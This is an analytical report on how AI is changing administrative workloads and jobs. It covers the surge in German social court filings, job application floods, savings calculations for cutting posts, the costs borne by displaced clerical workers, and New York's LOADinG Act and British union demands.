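The best-known figure is a 55% rise in 2025 in urgent applications, which ask for a provisional ruling, to the social courts of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. These courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, an association of judges, reports the figure in its statement *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026) and attributes part of the rise to AI. Schmitz and colleagues present the 55% as a rise in caseload, not just in urgent applications, and write that some social courts largely attribute it to AI-generated claims. Ordinary lawsuits in the state, which are far more numerous, rose by 9%, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to the official statistics in Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

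One of the state's eight social courts has published enough detail to show what happened to its workload. These figures are from Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |
| Ordinary lawsuits | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10% |
| All new cases | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13% |
| Cases closed | 11,275 | 10,375 | −8% |
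| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 31.33 | 29.43 | −6% |
| New cases per judge | 305.5 | 368.7 | +21% |

The court thinks AI is largely responsible for the jump in urgent applications. Many came from people without a lawyer, and the texts written by chatbots were often extremely long and sometimes relied on invented laws or judgments. But even if AI caused all 375 extra applications, they would equal only 4% of the previous year's caseload. The court also attributes some of the jump to a regional authority's change in policy on paying for assistants in nurseries, because most of the resulting disputes were urgent cases. Total filings in 2025 were still well below the 13,343 of 2016.

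Hardship is the main rival explanation to AI. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent court cases against jobcentres across Germany rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026, and objections to jobcentre decisions rose by 31%. The study it discusses suggests that growing financial pressure on people with low incomes may have contributed. Both hardship and AI would probably raise urgent cases more than ordinary ones. Someone who cannot pay the rent needs a quick ruling, and according to the judges' association, chatbots sometimes advise people to go to court before they have applied to the jobcentre.

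Tax courts are a useful comparison because jobcentre decisions do not affect them. Urgent cases there also rose by 55% in 2025, from 961 to 1,485, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Verfahren zur Gewährung von vorläufigem Rechtsschutz vor den Finanzgerichten* (2026). This makes a shared cause such as AI more likely, although a weak economy could also lead more people to contest their tax bills. When members of parliament asked about AI-written filings outside the social courts, the federal government replied that it had no concrete findings of a current increase (Bundestag, 2026). The social courts do not count AI-written filings, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Checking a random sample of filings from before and after 2025 would give at least a rough estimate of AI's share.

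### Job applications

The median filled job attracted 69 applicants in 2026, up from 58 a year earlier, according to figures from Workday, which makes human resources software. The figures are cited in *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post by Past the Bots, a company that checks CVs for job-seekers. The post also reports that 84% of job-seekers had used AI in their search. Job-seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic, according to LinkedIn's CEO (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). A shortage of jobs would raise both applicants per job and applications per job-seeker even without AI, and neither figure is specific to universities.

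In the recruitment example, more applicants per job raise the time spent on each vacancy (t), but not the number of vacancies (V). If staff spend three minutes reading each application, eleven more applicants add 33 minutes per vacancy, raising the total from 8.2 hours to 8.75. The service then needs seven posts instead of 6.56, so it can still lose one. The whole saving would disappear if each vacancy attracted 36 extra applicants. If software scores the applications and staff read only the best, the extra ones add very little staff time.

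Two-thirds of UK employers surveyed by the recruitment agency Robert Half said AI-generated applications were slowing down their hiring, but Workday's data show the time to fill a job barely changing, at around 60 days. Recruiters may be handling more applications in the same number of days, which would feel slower. They may also be neglecting other tasks, such as giving feedback. In a New Zealand survey, 40% of the workforce reported getting little or no feedback after an unsuccessful application, and a manager at the software firm behind the survey said floods of applications sometimes overwhelmed employers (Edmunds, 2026, *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*).

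### Emails and appeals

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures on whether emails to universities and public offices have become longer or more frequent because of AI. The Foreign Office's monthly figure is an average since March 2024, so it does not show a trend. The closest evidence is Schmitz and colleagues' dataset, which includes complaints to regulators, freedom of information requests and comments on planning proposals. Like emails, these are free text, but people write them for more serious reasons than most enquiries.

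Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk where success is worth money, where the effort of applying used to put people off, and where the office has a legal duty to deal with each request. At a university, appeals against exclusion and applications for hardship grants fit this description much better than questions about term dates. If a chatbot saves five minutes per enquiry and an appeal takes five hours, one extra appeal cancels the saving on 60 enquiries.

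### Fees, limits, redesign, staff and AI

Governments had explicitly responded to the surge in just over half of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made it harder or more expensive to submit requests in 14, and redesigned part of the service in 13. Institutions can also hire more people or reduce what applicants stand to gain.

| Response | Effect on administrative jobs | Effect on access |
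|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fewer cases, so less work, apart from collecting fees and granting exemptions | Deters people with little money, including some with good claims |
| Limits on requests per person | Less work from heavy users, but no relief from long submissions | Mostly affects people who make repeated requests |
| Smaller entitlements | Fewer applications in the long run, perhaps more appeals at first | People who qualify get less or nothing |
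| Redesign | Lower t, and temporary work for specialists | Usually easier, except for people who struggle with online forms |
| More staff | More posts | Service can stay open to everyone |
| AI on the receiving side | Less need for extra posts, but more checking | Faster replies, with a risk of wrongful rejection |

Fees are attractive because an institution can introduce them quickly. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. German social courts rarely charge claimants. But in November 2026 the state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to taz. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee after filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

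Such a fee would also affect people with valid claims. Sell reports that a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. In Saxony, claimants succeeded in 21% of the lawsuits that ended with a ruling, and authorities gave way in another 1,403, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Refunding the fee to winners would help, but they would still need the money upfront. A fee also would not shorten a 300-page filing from someone who pays it.

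The judges' association would prefer an online application process with built-in help. A question at the start about whether the person had applied to the jobcentre could keep one of the chatbots' common mistakes from reaching a judge. This kind of redesign protects access better than a fee, but large projects can take years. All 13 redesigns in the dataset were small changes, such as a South Korean service for checking whether case numbers are genuine.

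AI tools on the receiving side mostly handle one step, such as detecting AI-generated medical certificates in Brazil. In recruitment, suspicion of AI can harm honest applicants. In a survey reported in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026), 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-generated. The survey measures only employers' beliefs, since they seldom find out who sent an application they rejected.

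### When extra work protects jobs

Extra work keeps people in their posts only if someone pays for the hours and the institution does not give the new cases to AI. A hypothetical office handles 15,000 cases a year at one hour each, so it needs ten posts of 1,500 hours. If AI cuts the time per case to 0.8 hours, the office needs eight posts. If the number of cases then grows by 25%, it needs ten again.

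| What the institution does | Staff hours needed | Posts funded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle the extra cases and the budget follows | 15,000 | 10 | All ten posts survive |
| Staff handle them, but the budget has already fallen | 15,000 | 8 | 3,750 cases wait |
| AI handles them, with six minutes of checking each | 12,375 | 8.25 | Nearly two posts go |

In the last row, volume would have to triple before the office needed ten people again. The break-even condition assumes that an extra case takes as long as an average one, which stops being true once AI handles the extra cases. Some of them may be hard for AI to handle, because a long appeal that cites invented case law needs an expert to sort it out. Such cases would protect the jobs of caseworkers and lawyers more than those of the clerks who register the papers.

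Evidence from the German courts suggests that budgets respond slowly, if at all, to changes in caseload. In Duisburg the number of judges fell by 6% while new cases rose by 13%. The court's president left that summer, so part of the fall may be a temporary vacancy, and the court gives no comparable trend for its 80 other employees. Lawsuits did not take longer on average, but the backlog grew by 4%. Budgets may adjust more readily when work declines. Another court in the state cut staff in 2024, when relatively few cases were coming in, according to Sozialgericht Münster's *Kurz Info zum Jahresbericht 2024*. Bavaria's government said in an answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, that three years of rising filings in its labour and social courts are not enough by themselves to draw conclusions about staffing.

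Governments do sometimes fund extra staff. ING's Marieke Blom noted that hiring picked up after earlier Dutch civil service cuts, and HMRC received money to hire staff to tackle fraud and error. A tax authority can hope to recover more than it spends on extra staff, but a benefits office has a weaker case because answering more claims increases both staff costs and benefit payments.

Whether a university can pay for more administrators to handle extra work depends on where the work comes from. If student numbers grow by 10%, fees or public funding usually grow too and can cover the extra staff. If the same number of students send twice as many emails, the university has more work but no extra income.

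## Who bears the loss when administrative posts go

When an administrative post is cut, the harm depends on who loses it and how easily that person can find another job. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many economists worry more about customer service representatives, bookkeepers and similar workers than about the groups that dominate public debate.

### Which workers would find it hardest to move

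Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering about 96% of the US workforce, on how well the people in them could cope with losing their jobs. They call this "adaptive capacity". The score combines four measures:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth after unsecured debts, not counting a home, business or car.
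- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight for large and growing ones.
- Local job density: the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation tend to work.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre put the measures on a common scale, give them equal weight and rank occupations by the average. A score of 14 means an occupation's average worker is better placed than 14% of American workers. They then compare the scores with an existing measure of AI exposure.

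Exposed workers are usually well placed to change jobs, because many are managers, lawyers or software developers with savings and skills that other employers want. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million have above-median adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical and administrative work. The table shows some highly exposed occupations that are common in universities or government offices.

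| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 50% | 15 |
| Eligibility interviewers for government programmes | 156,000 | 59% | 18 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
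| Receptionists and information clerks | 965,000 | 58% | 30 |

The 6.1 million figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Office clerks account for 2.5 million of it, and their score of 22 puts them barely inside the bottom quarter. A slightly different formula could leave them out, while a cut-off of 30 would add nearly a million receptionists. Clerical jobs also scored poorly in the other versions of the index that Manning and Aguirre tested, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact number.

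Manning and Aguirre warn that exposure means potential changes to tasks, "not inevitable displacement", and that neither measure can predict who will lose a job. The index could also overstate workers' prospects in a broad wave of automation, because it is based on evidence from more isolated job losses. A payroll clerk's skills may transfer well to other office jobs, but that helps much less if AI is also reducing the number of those jobs.

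### Women, university towns and state capitals

About 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a version of the research for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The index does not take sex into account, so the figure reflects how many women do these jobs. Support jobs have long given women without advanced degrees a stable way into the middle class, and losing these jobs could reduce household incomes and retirement savings (TechRepublic's *AI Threat Is Greater in Jobs With Higher Shares of Women*).

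The places with the highest shares of these workers include university towns, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals, such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. The differences between areas are modest, however. These workers make up 3.9% of local workers on average, with a range of 2.4% to 6.9%, and in 90% of areas the share is between 3.1% and 5.2%. In a town with 20,000 workers, the average share would be 780 people and the highest 1,380. Large cities have lower shares but more of these workers in total.

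A small town's lack of other employers may matter more than its share of clerks. A secretary dismissed by a Chicago university can apply to many other offices, but in Laramie the university may have been the main employer of secretaries. The index gives both secretaries the same score because it measures occupations rather than individuals. Manning and Aguirre cite Swedish research in which people who lost jobs in thinly populated areas lost substantially more in earnings.

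### What job loss costs a clerical worker

Every two years the US government surveys people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished the post. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), cover people who lost a job in one of these ways between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it. The figures show each group's situation in January 2026.

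| Job lost | In work | Unemployed | Not looking for work or retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| Government, all occupations | 57.8% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Private education, all occupations | 55.9% | 36.5% | 7.7% |

Clerical workers were almost as likely as others to have found a job, but much more likely to still be looking for one. They were less likely to have left the labour force, perhaps because they could not afford to. The survey covers about 60,000 households, so the clerical figures probably come from about 150 people at most and are only approximate. The last two rows include teachers, managers and others as well as clerks.

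Many people who lose a job earn less in their next one. Among workers in all occupations who moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. More than a quarter earned at least 20% less. People aged 55 to 64 were also less likely to have a job again (57%) than those aged 25 to 54 (73%).

The losses can last for years. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs study that followed more than 20,000 Americans. When people lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next decade than those of people who never lost a job. Other people who lost jobs fell behind by about five points, so about half of the gap comes from losing any job. Younger, college-educated and urban workers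 lost roughly half as much as others in shrinking occupations.

European studies of routine jobs, which include factory work and much clerical work, also find heavy losses. In Sweden, displaced routine workers lost an extra year's worth of earnings and spent 180 more days unemployed compared with displaced non-routine workers, according to *Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (2022). Blien, Dauth and Roth (2019), in *Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied mass layoffs in Germany between 1980 and 2010. Workers from more routine jobs lost more, at first mainly because they worked fewer days. Those who found jobs were more likely to have changed occupation and tended to be near the bottom of the new occupation's pay range.

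The evidence on retraining is mixed. In the Goldman Sachs study, people who took a vocational or technical course within three years had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were less likely to become unemployed again. The Swedish study found no evidence that switching to non-routine work reduced routine workers' losses, and those who switched seemed to do worse for the first few years. Neither comparison is a fair test, because motivated people may be more likely to retrain, and people may switch occupation only after failing to find their old kind of job. But even if the course caused the whole gain, two points would cover only about a fifth of the ten-point shortfall. Ant Bagshaw's plan to retrain university staff before their jobs go might work better, but it would have to work much better to prevent most of the loss.

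### What happened to telephone operators

These studies follow people who lost their jobs, but automation also affects people who would have applied for those jobs later. Both groups were affected when American telephone operators' work was automated. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the country's network, replacing most of the women who had connected local calls by hand. In each city that adopted them, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

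*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies telephone operators in cities that switched to dial service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators from one census to the next, using online family trees to trace women whose surnames had changed on marriage. They compared these operators with others in cities that had not switched, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

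Women who were already telephone operators when their city automated did worse. Those who were over 25 at the first census were about seven percentage points less likely to be working ten years later. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than those of comparable operators elsewhere. Redeployment helped only a few, since automation raised their chance of having a different kind of job in the telephone industry by just one percentage point.

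The next generation did much better. Young women in cities that had switched were as likely to be working as those elsewhere. Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs with similar pay, while teenagers more often took lower-paid restaurant work. But young women's employment did fall after the switch in cities where the Great Depression began most severely, which suggests that finding other work depended on whether other employers were hiring.

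This history is only partly reassuring for future clerks. Telephone automation removed one occupation while office work was expanding, and AI can now do much of that office work. A school-leaver who cannot get a job on a university enquiries desk may have to look for work outside offices. But each city switched its telephones in a few minutes, while universities and ministries will probably cut posts over several years, giving young people more time to choose other careers.

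### How attrition moves the cost to applicants

The operators who already had the job lost more than the women who would have applied for it later. This is a good argument for cutting posts through attrition, which leaves vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing current staff.

Suppose a university with 40 administrators wants to cut six posts, and 6% of its administrators leave each year. If it dismisses six people at once, it then hires about two people a year to replace those who leave from the remaining 34. If it relies on attrition instead, it hires nobody for about two and a half years, until six people have left.

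| Group | Six dismissals now | Attrition over two and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff dismissed | Six | None |
| Staff who remain | More work where managers choose to cut | More work wherever someone happens to leave |
| Applicants | About five openings | No openings |

The university ends up with 34 administrators whether it dismisses staff or relies on attrition. Attrition protects the six people who would have lost their jobs, but it means about five applicants are not hired. An applicant usually loses less than a dismissed employee, because another employer may offer similar work. Applicants also have no union, redundancy payment or right to consultation, and seldom know that the university would have hired them. Managers and unions can therefore agree on attrition without hearing from the applicants who lose out. If many employers do this at once, the result could look like the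 fall in young Americans' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Some applicants are older workers who have lost jobs elsewhere. A 57-year-old clerk dismissed by one college will take longer to find work if other colleges have frozen hiring. Cutting posts through attrition also gives little protection to people on temporary contracts, because an employer can let those contracts run out without dismissing anyone.

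Staff who stay keep their pay but may have more to do, because the AI assistants in the trials saved too little time to replace a colleague in a small team. Attrition makes this worse because people do not necessarily leave the offices where AI saves the most time. The work may also get harder, since a chatbot that answers simple questions leaves staff with a larger share of angry or distressed callers. Harder work could eventually bring better pay, as it did for American accounting clerks.

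### Losing the posts where managers learn the work

An institution that stops filling junior posts also loses a way of training managers. An admissions manager who once processed applications knows which rules applicants misunderstand and which exceptions cause trouble. If a university chooses five team leaders a year from 100 junior administrators, it can promote the best one in 20. With only 50 juniors, it has to promote one in ten or recruit from outside. A three-year hiring freeze also means that, several years later, few people will have the usual experience for promotion.

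After automation, the telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross note that this work was more complex and required more experienced operators, although the companies had almost stopped hiring beginners. An office that uses AI for routine enquiries could have the same problem. It would still need people to handle difficult cases and notice when the software is wrong, and staff have traditionally learned to do this work by answering routine enquiries.

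Junior staff also lose chances to advance. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans have become much less likely to move into better-paid occupations since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. It also found that people invest less in education and housing when they expect to earn less over their lifetimes. Factory careers differ from office careers, so this is only indirect evidence about clerks.

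Institutions can find managers in other ways. The British civil service has filled more senior posts even as its junior grades shrank, although grade inflation may explain much of that shift. Some junior tasks, such as copying details between forms, teach very little, and trainees might learn faster by working on difficult cases under supervision. But a trainee who processes routine applications does useful work while learning. If software takes over those applications, the university has to pay for the training separately, and a finance director looking for cashable savings may decide not to.

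## How institutions weigh savings against jobs

An institution considering whether to close an administrative post has to work out how much of the time saved by AI it can turn into money, then decide whether that money justifies the effect on the service and the staff. The recruitment service with eight posts can illustrate both steps, using invented costs.

### From hours saved to money saved

Savings are measured against a baseline, which HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) defines as the spending and output a department would expect without the change. This can differ from last year's spending and output. The recruitment service fills 1,200 vacancies a year at 10 hours each, or 12,000 hours in total, and the AI tool reduces the time per vacancy to 8.2 hours, including checking. Suppose the university also freezes some hiring in the year the tool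 arrives, so vacancies fall to 1,080. Staff then spend 8,856 hours on recruitment, 3,144 fewer than the year before. Without the tool they would have spent 10,800 hours, so the tool saved 1,944 hours and the freeze saved the other 1,200.

Many offices lack the records to measure what automation saves. British departments know the total cost of running their services, but some do not know in detail where inefficient processes and poor data raise costs, according to the National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*. A university that has never timed its recruitment process has to do so before it introduces an AI tool, because staff cannot time the old process once they have stopped using it.

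Next, the institution has to measure the saving. The chair of the UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned one such estimate in a letter to the Cabinet Office, *AI efficiencies* (2026). He asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" saving of 26 minutes per person per day, how saved time would become a benefit, and whether they had allowed for licences, training, cyber security, maintenance and new roles.

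Universities don't seem to measure the return on AI much either. In a 2026 EDUCAUSE survey of nearly 2,000 higher education staff, 92% said their institution had a strategy for using AI at work, but only 13% said it measured the return on investment (Cook, *Leading Institutional Transformation in the Age of AI*). Some respondents may not know what their finance office measures.

The university then has to separate cashable savings from freed time. In a normal year the tool frees 2,160 hours. If a post costs £40,000 a year, including pension and employer taxes, those hours are worth £57,600. But the service can close only one whole post, so the cashable saving is £40,000. The other 660 hours, worth £17,600, are spread across seven people, and the service may need them when many vacancies arrive at once.

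This example assumes that the software costs £20,000 for set-up, training and security checks, plus £12,000 a year for licences and maintenance, or £56,000 over three years. Checking takes 720 hours a year, worth £19,200, but the figure of 8.2 hours per vacancy already includes that time, so the university should not deduct it again.

### Dismissal, redeployment and attrition over three years

The university also has to choose how to close the post. In this example, dismissal takes three months of consultation and notice and costs £15,000 in severance. Redeployment takes six months because a suitable vacancy has to come up elsewhere in the university, and it costs £8,000 in retraining and slower work at first. With attrition, the university waits for someone to resign. If annual turnover is 12%, about one of the eight staff leaves each year (8 × 0.12 = 0.96).

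| Option | Post closes after | Pay saved in three years | One-off cost | Software | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 3 months | £110,000 | £15,000 | £56,000 | £39,000 |
| Redeployment | 6 months | £100,000 | £8,000 | £56,000 | £36,000 |
| Attrition | 12 months | £80,000 | None | £56,000 | £24,000 |
| Keep all eight posts | Never | None | None | £56,000 | −£56,000 |

A business case that counted all the freed time as money would have shown a gross saving of £172,800 over the three years. The real savings over that period are far smaller, but from the fourth year each of the three ways of closing the post saves £28,000 a year.

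Redeployment saves this much only if the employee fills a vacancy for which the university would otherwise have hired an outsider. If the university creates a new job for the employee, its pay bill stays the same.

The ranking also depends heavily on severance and turnover. The British government's current exit schemes cost about £63,000 per person, and at that price dismissal would lose the university £9,000 over three years. Attrition is cheap only where people leave often. At the University of Leeds's turnover rates, a team of eight would wait 19 to 30 months for someone to resign. If that took 19 months, the pay saved would barely cover the software, and if it took 30, the university would be £36,000 worse off at the end of the third year.

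Attrition can remove more than one post without dismissals. The tool frees 1.44 posts, and at 0.96 leavers a year, that many would go in about 18 months on average. In practice, people leave one at a time, so the service would close one post after about a year. When a second person resigned, probably more than a year later, it could hire a replacement on 56% of full-time hours. This would save about £15,000 more by the end of the third year than closing only one post, but it would leave no spare hours for busy weeks.

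Keeping all eight posts costs £56,000 and frees 6,480 hours of staff time over three years, which is about £8.60 per hour freed. An hour of staff time normally costs £26.67. So the tool could be a good purchase even if the university cuts no jobs, provided the staff have worthwhile work to do in the freed time.

Dismissal is riskier than attrition because the tool may disappoint. Suppose the tool saves nothing and the university cancels it after a year. If the university has dismissed someone, it has wasted £15,000 on severance and has to spend perhaps £5,000 on hiring and training a replacement. With attrition, it avoids both costs because it can fill the first vacancy as it normally would. Dismissal therefore saves £15,000 more than attrition if the tool works and costs £20,000 more if it fails. On average, dismissal saves more unless the chance of failure is above 43% (15 / 35).

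### Service, staff and review

A team of seven has 10,500 working hours a year, so it can fill 1,200 vacancies only if each takes 8.75 hours or less. With the tool, each vacancy takes 8.2 hours, which leaves a margin of 33 minutes. If checking took 70 minutes per vacancy instead of 36, the team would fall behind and departments would wait longer for new staff.

The university can also use the 8.75-hour figure to review its decision. If the average time per vacancy stays above that level for several months, it should reopen the post. But it can do so only if it has kept some of the savings in reserve, and a finance director who has already spent the money elsewhere will probably refuse.

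The comparison so far leaves out what the dismissed worker loses. Suppose a clerk earned £30,000, takes nine months to find work and then earns 10% less. By the end of the third year, the clerk has lost £28,500 in pay, or £13,500 after severance. This is almost as much as the £15,000 the university gains by choosing dismissal over attrition, so dismissal mainly shifts the cost from the university to the clerk. Nine months may be optimistic, given how hard many clerical workers find it to move. Under attrition, the loss falls on an applicant who would otherwise have been hired, and who usually loses less.

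The university should consult staff before it fixes the number of posts, while they can still correct the figures. Recruiters, for example, are likely to know which checks the trial skipped. In Britain, collective consultation is required only when an employer plans at least 20 dismissals, but an employment tribunal can find a single dismissal unfair if the employer never consulted the person.

### What the Treasury counts and leaves out

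British departments report efficiencies and savings under HM Treasury's *Government Efficiency Framework*. An "efficiency" means getting the same output for less money, or more output for the same money. A "saving" means lower planned spending for another reason, such as falling demand or a cancelled project.

HM Treasury reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies and £7.2 billion of savings for 2025–26, about £16 billion in total. More than two-thirds of the efficiencies came from the health department, so most of them have little to do with office work in ministries.

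This total has no separate figure for AI, and the published categories are too broad to work one out. Technology and digital transformation, which includes automation, accounted for £366 million (4%) of the efficiencies. Workforce and organisation accounted for £1.9 billion (21%), but this combines staff cuts, pay restraint and higher productivity. A department that replaced clerks with a chatbot could report the saving under either category, or under service redesign. The published example closest to clerical work is at the Department for Work and Pensions, which saved about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to phone.

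The Treasury counts efficiencies after deducting the cost of achieving them, including investment in technology and the cost of the transition, which would normally include severance. It does not deduct a dismissed clerk's lost earnings or the remaining staff's unpaid overtime, because neither is public spending.

The Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising proposals before ministers approve them, is broader in scope and covers costs and benefits to society as a whole. In principle, these costs could include the work a clerk would have done during nine months of unemployment. Severance is largely a transfer from taxpayers to the clerk, so it is a much smaller cost to society than to the employer. Such an appraisal could therefore favour attrition where an efficiency report would favour dismissal.

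The definition of efficiency excludes cuts intended to reduce output or quality. It gives less protection against an unintended decline, because someone has to measure the decline before anyone can correct the figures. Otto and Donaghy similarly say that the government's measures do not adequately distinguish doing the same with less from becoming more productive. Cutting staff before automation works may therefore count as an efficiency even when it reduces what the state can do.

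The Treasury checked these figures with departments' own finance teams, but the National Audit Office did not audit them. Markson's *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss* quotes the office's head, Gareth Davies, as saying that planned savings had "too often in the past" failed to materialise. The Institute for Government, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, calls on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did.

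Departments will have to keep finding efficiencies whether or not AI provides them. In *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, the UK government expects every department to achieve technical efficiencies of at least 1% in every future year, which means producing the same output with fewer resources. The 2021 spending review also planned savings of 5% over three years, according to economists at the IFS, a research institute that studies public finances. A manager with an annual target has a reason to report freed time as money saved, which makes an outside check more important.

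### What New York forbids

New York State's LOADinG Act, first signed in December 2024, takes part of this decision away from managers by restricting how public employers use AI. The latest amendments are in the State Senate's *S. 8831*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in February 2026. The law now covers most of the state's public employers, including its community colleges and both public university systems.

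It contains two main prohibitions:

- Job loss: using AI must not result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees. This includes cuts to their wages, benefits or regular hours, but not to overtime.
- Transfer of work: an employer must not transfer to an AI system duties that its employees currently perform.

The ban on transferring work is much stricter, because it applies even if everyone keeps their job and pay. Read literally, it could stop a state university from using AI to sift job applications even if the university promised to keep all eight recruiters.

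The law's practical reach is uncertain. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes the job protections, points out in *New York’s LOADinG Act* that the state defines an AI system narrowly. The system has to make a prediction, recommendation or decision that directly affects the public, and basic automation does not count. An assistant that drafts letters for an official to approve might therefore fall outside the law, while software that recommends which applicants to interview is more likely to be covered. The institute found no reported disputes under the law and no ruling on what "displacement" means.

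A dispute in Nassau County shows how the two bans differ. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association, a public-sector union, complained that the district attorney's office had automated the entry of case details, reducing its members' overtime. The law did not yet cover counties, so the union relied on its contract and bargaining law. It could now also use the ban on transferring work. The ban on job loss would help less, because it does not cover lost overtime.

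The law's disclosure rules for universities and local governments are much narrower than its prohibitions. Each year these institutions must list the automated tools they use for employment decisions, but only "to the extent feasible". A tool that scores job applicants would probably appear on that list, while one that answers students' emails would not. Staff may therefore struggle to find out that AI has taken over some of their work. The sections on universities preserve existing bargaining rights but do not require consultation before an employer adopts AI. The legislature twice passed requirements for impact assessments and human review, then repealed them before they took effect.

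The original law gave unfilled posts more protection because it also banned the transfer of "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees", according to an earlier bill from the New York State Senate. The legislature deleted those words in February 2025, before they took effect. Under the present wording, the ban seems to apply if colleagues take over the vacancies a departing recruiter was handling, because employees still perform that work. If nobody has done the work for a year, the employer can argue that no employee "currently" performs it.

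The Manhattan Institute reads the law as blocking savings through attrition, because an employer can save this way only if it can reorganise the work of staff who leave. That reading is plausible where AI would take over the work, but the law does not require an employer to fill every vacancy. A union could also argue that closing an empty post because of AI is a "loss of position", and nobody has tested that argument either. An employer with low turnover might wait until the protections expire on 1 July 2028.

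Unions describe the law mainly as job protection. CSEA tells members in *Legislative Victory* (2026) that the law protects them from displacement by AI. During the debate on the original bill, an officer of another union said workers needed protection "from losing their jobs to AI systems", according to the Empire Center's *Unions reprogram NYS to do less with more*.

University staff in places without such a law depend largely on their union's contract. A contract can deal with a particular office or system in more detail than a law can, and it can require talks before a purchase. But it covers only the workers the union represents, and the union can trade an AI clause for higher pay in the next negotiation. The New York law sets a minimum that neither side can bargain away. The Professional Staff Congress, a union at the City University of New York, says it helped draft the amendments that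 extended the law to universities.

### What the PCS union has asked for

In April 2026 the British civil service union PCS asked the Cabinet Office to negotiate a national agreement on AI. The union wants a commitment to "no job losses, redundancies, or downgrades as a result of AI", according to Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026). Departments would also need the unions' agreement before introducing or redesigning any AI system, which is stronger than consultation because a union could refuse. PCS had already put both demands in a model agreement, which it described in a 2024 briefing.

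PCS also wants departments to provide documents before each AI project begins, including an assessment of its effect on jobs, plans for redeployment and training, and a "stop-action clause" for pausing the project. These documents would make the kind of calculation set out above easier to check, because staff would see the expected savings before any posts closed.

The union wants staff to share in the gains through higher pay or shorter hours, possibly a four-day week. In the recruitment example, the tool would almost make a four-day week possible. Eight people working four days a week supply 9,600 hours a year, but the work takes 9,840. Under this arrangement, the university would pay £56,000 for the software and make no cashable saving.

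A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AI offered huge opportunities, that a new national school would train civil servants to use it, and that AI was already saving time on administrative tasks, but did not address the job guarantee. In June the Cabinet Office launched a partnership agreement with three other unions, the FDA, Prospect and the POA (Markson, 2026, *Civil service unions agree partnership framework with Cabinet Office*). PCS was still pursuing an AI agreement in August, when its president wrote that the union's conference had instructed the leadership to negotiate one (Laidlaw, 2026, *The challenge of AI*).

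In a separate dispute over pay and jobs that autumn, PCS made broader demands, including guarantees against compulsory redundancies and an "end to damaging job-cut programmes" (Kaye, 2026, *The Re:View 16 October 2026*). PCS has since announced that its members voted for strike action.

| Law or demand | What it would forbid | What it requires only as information | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
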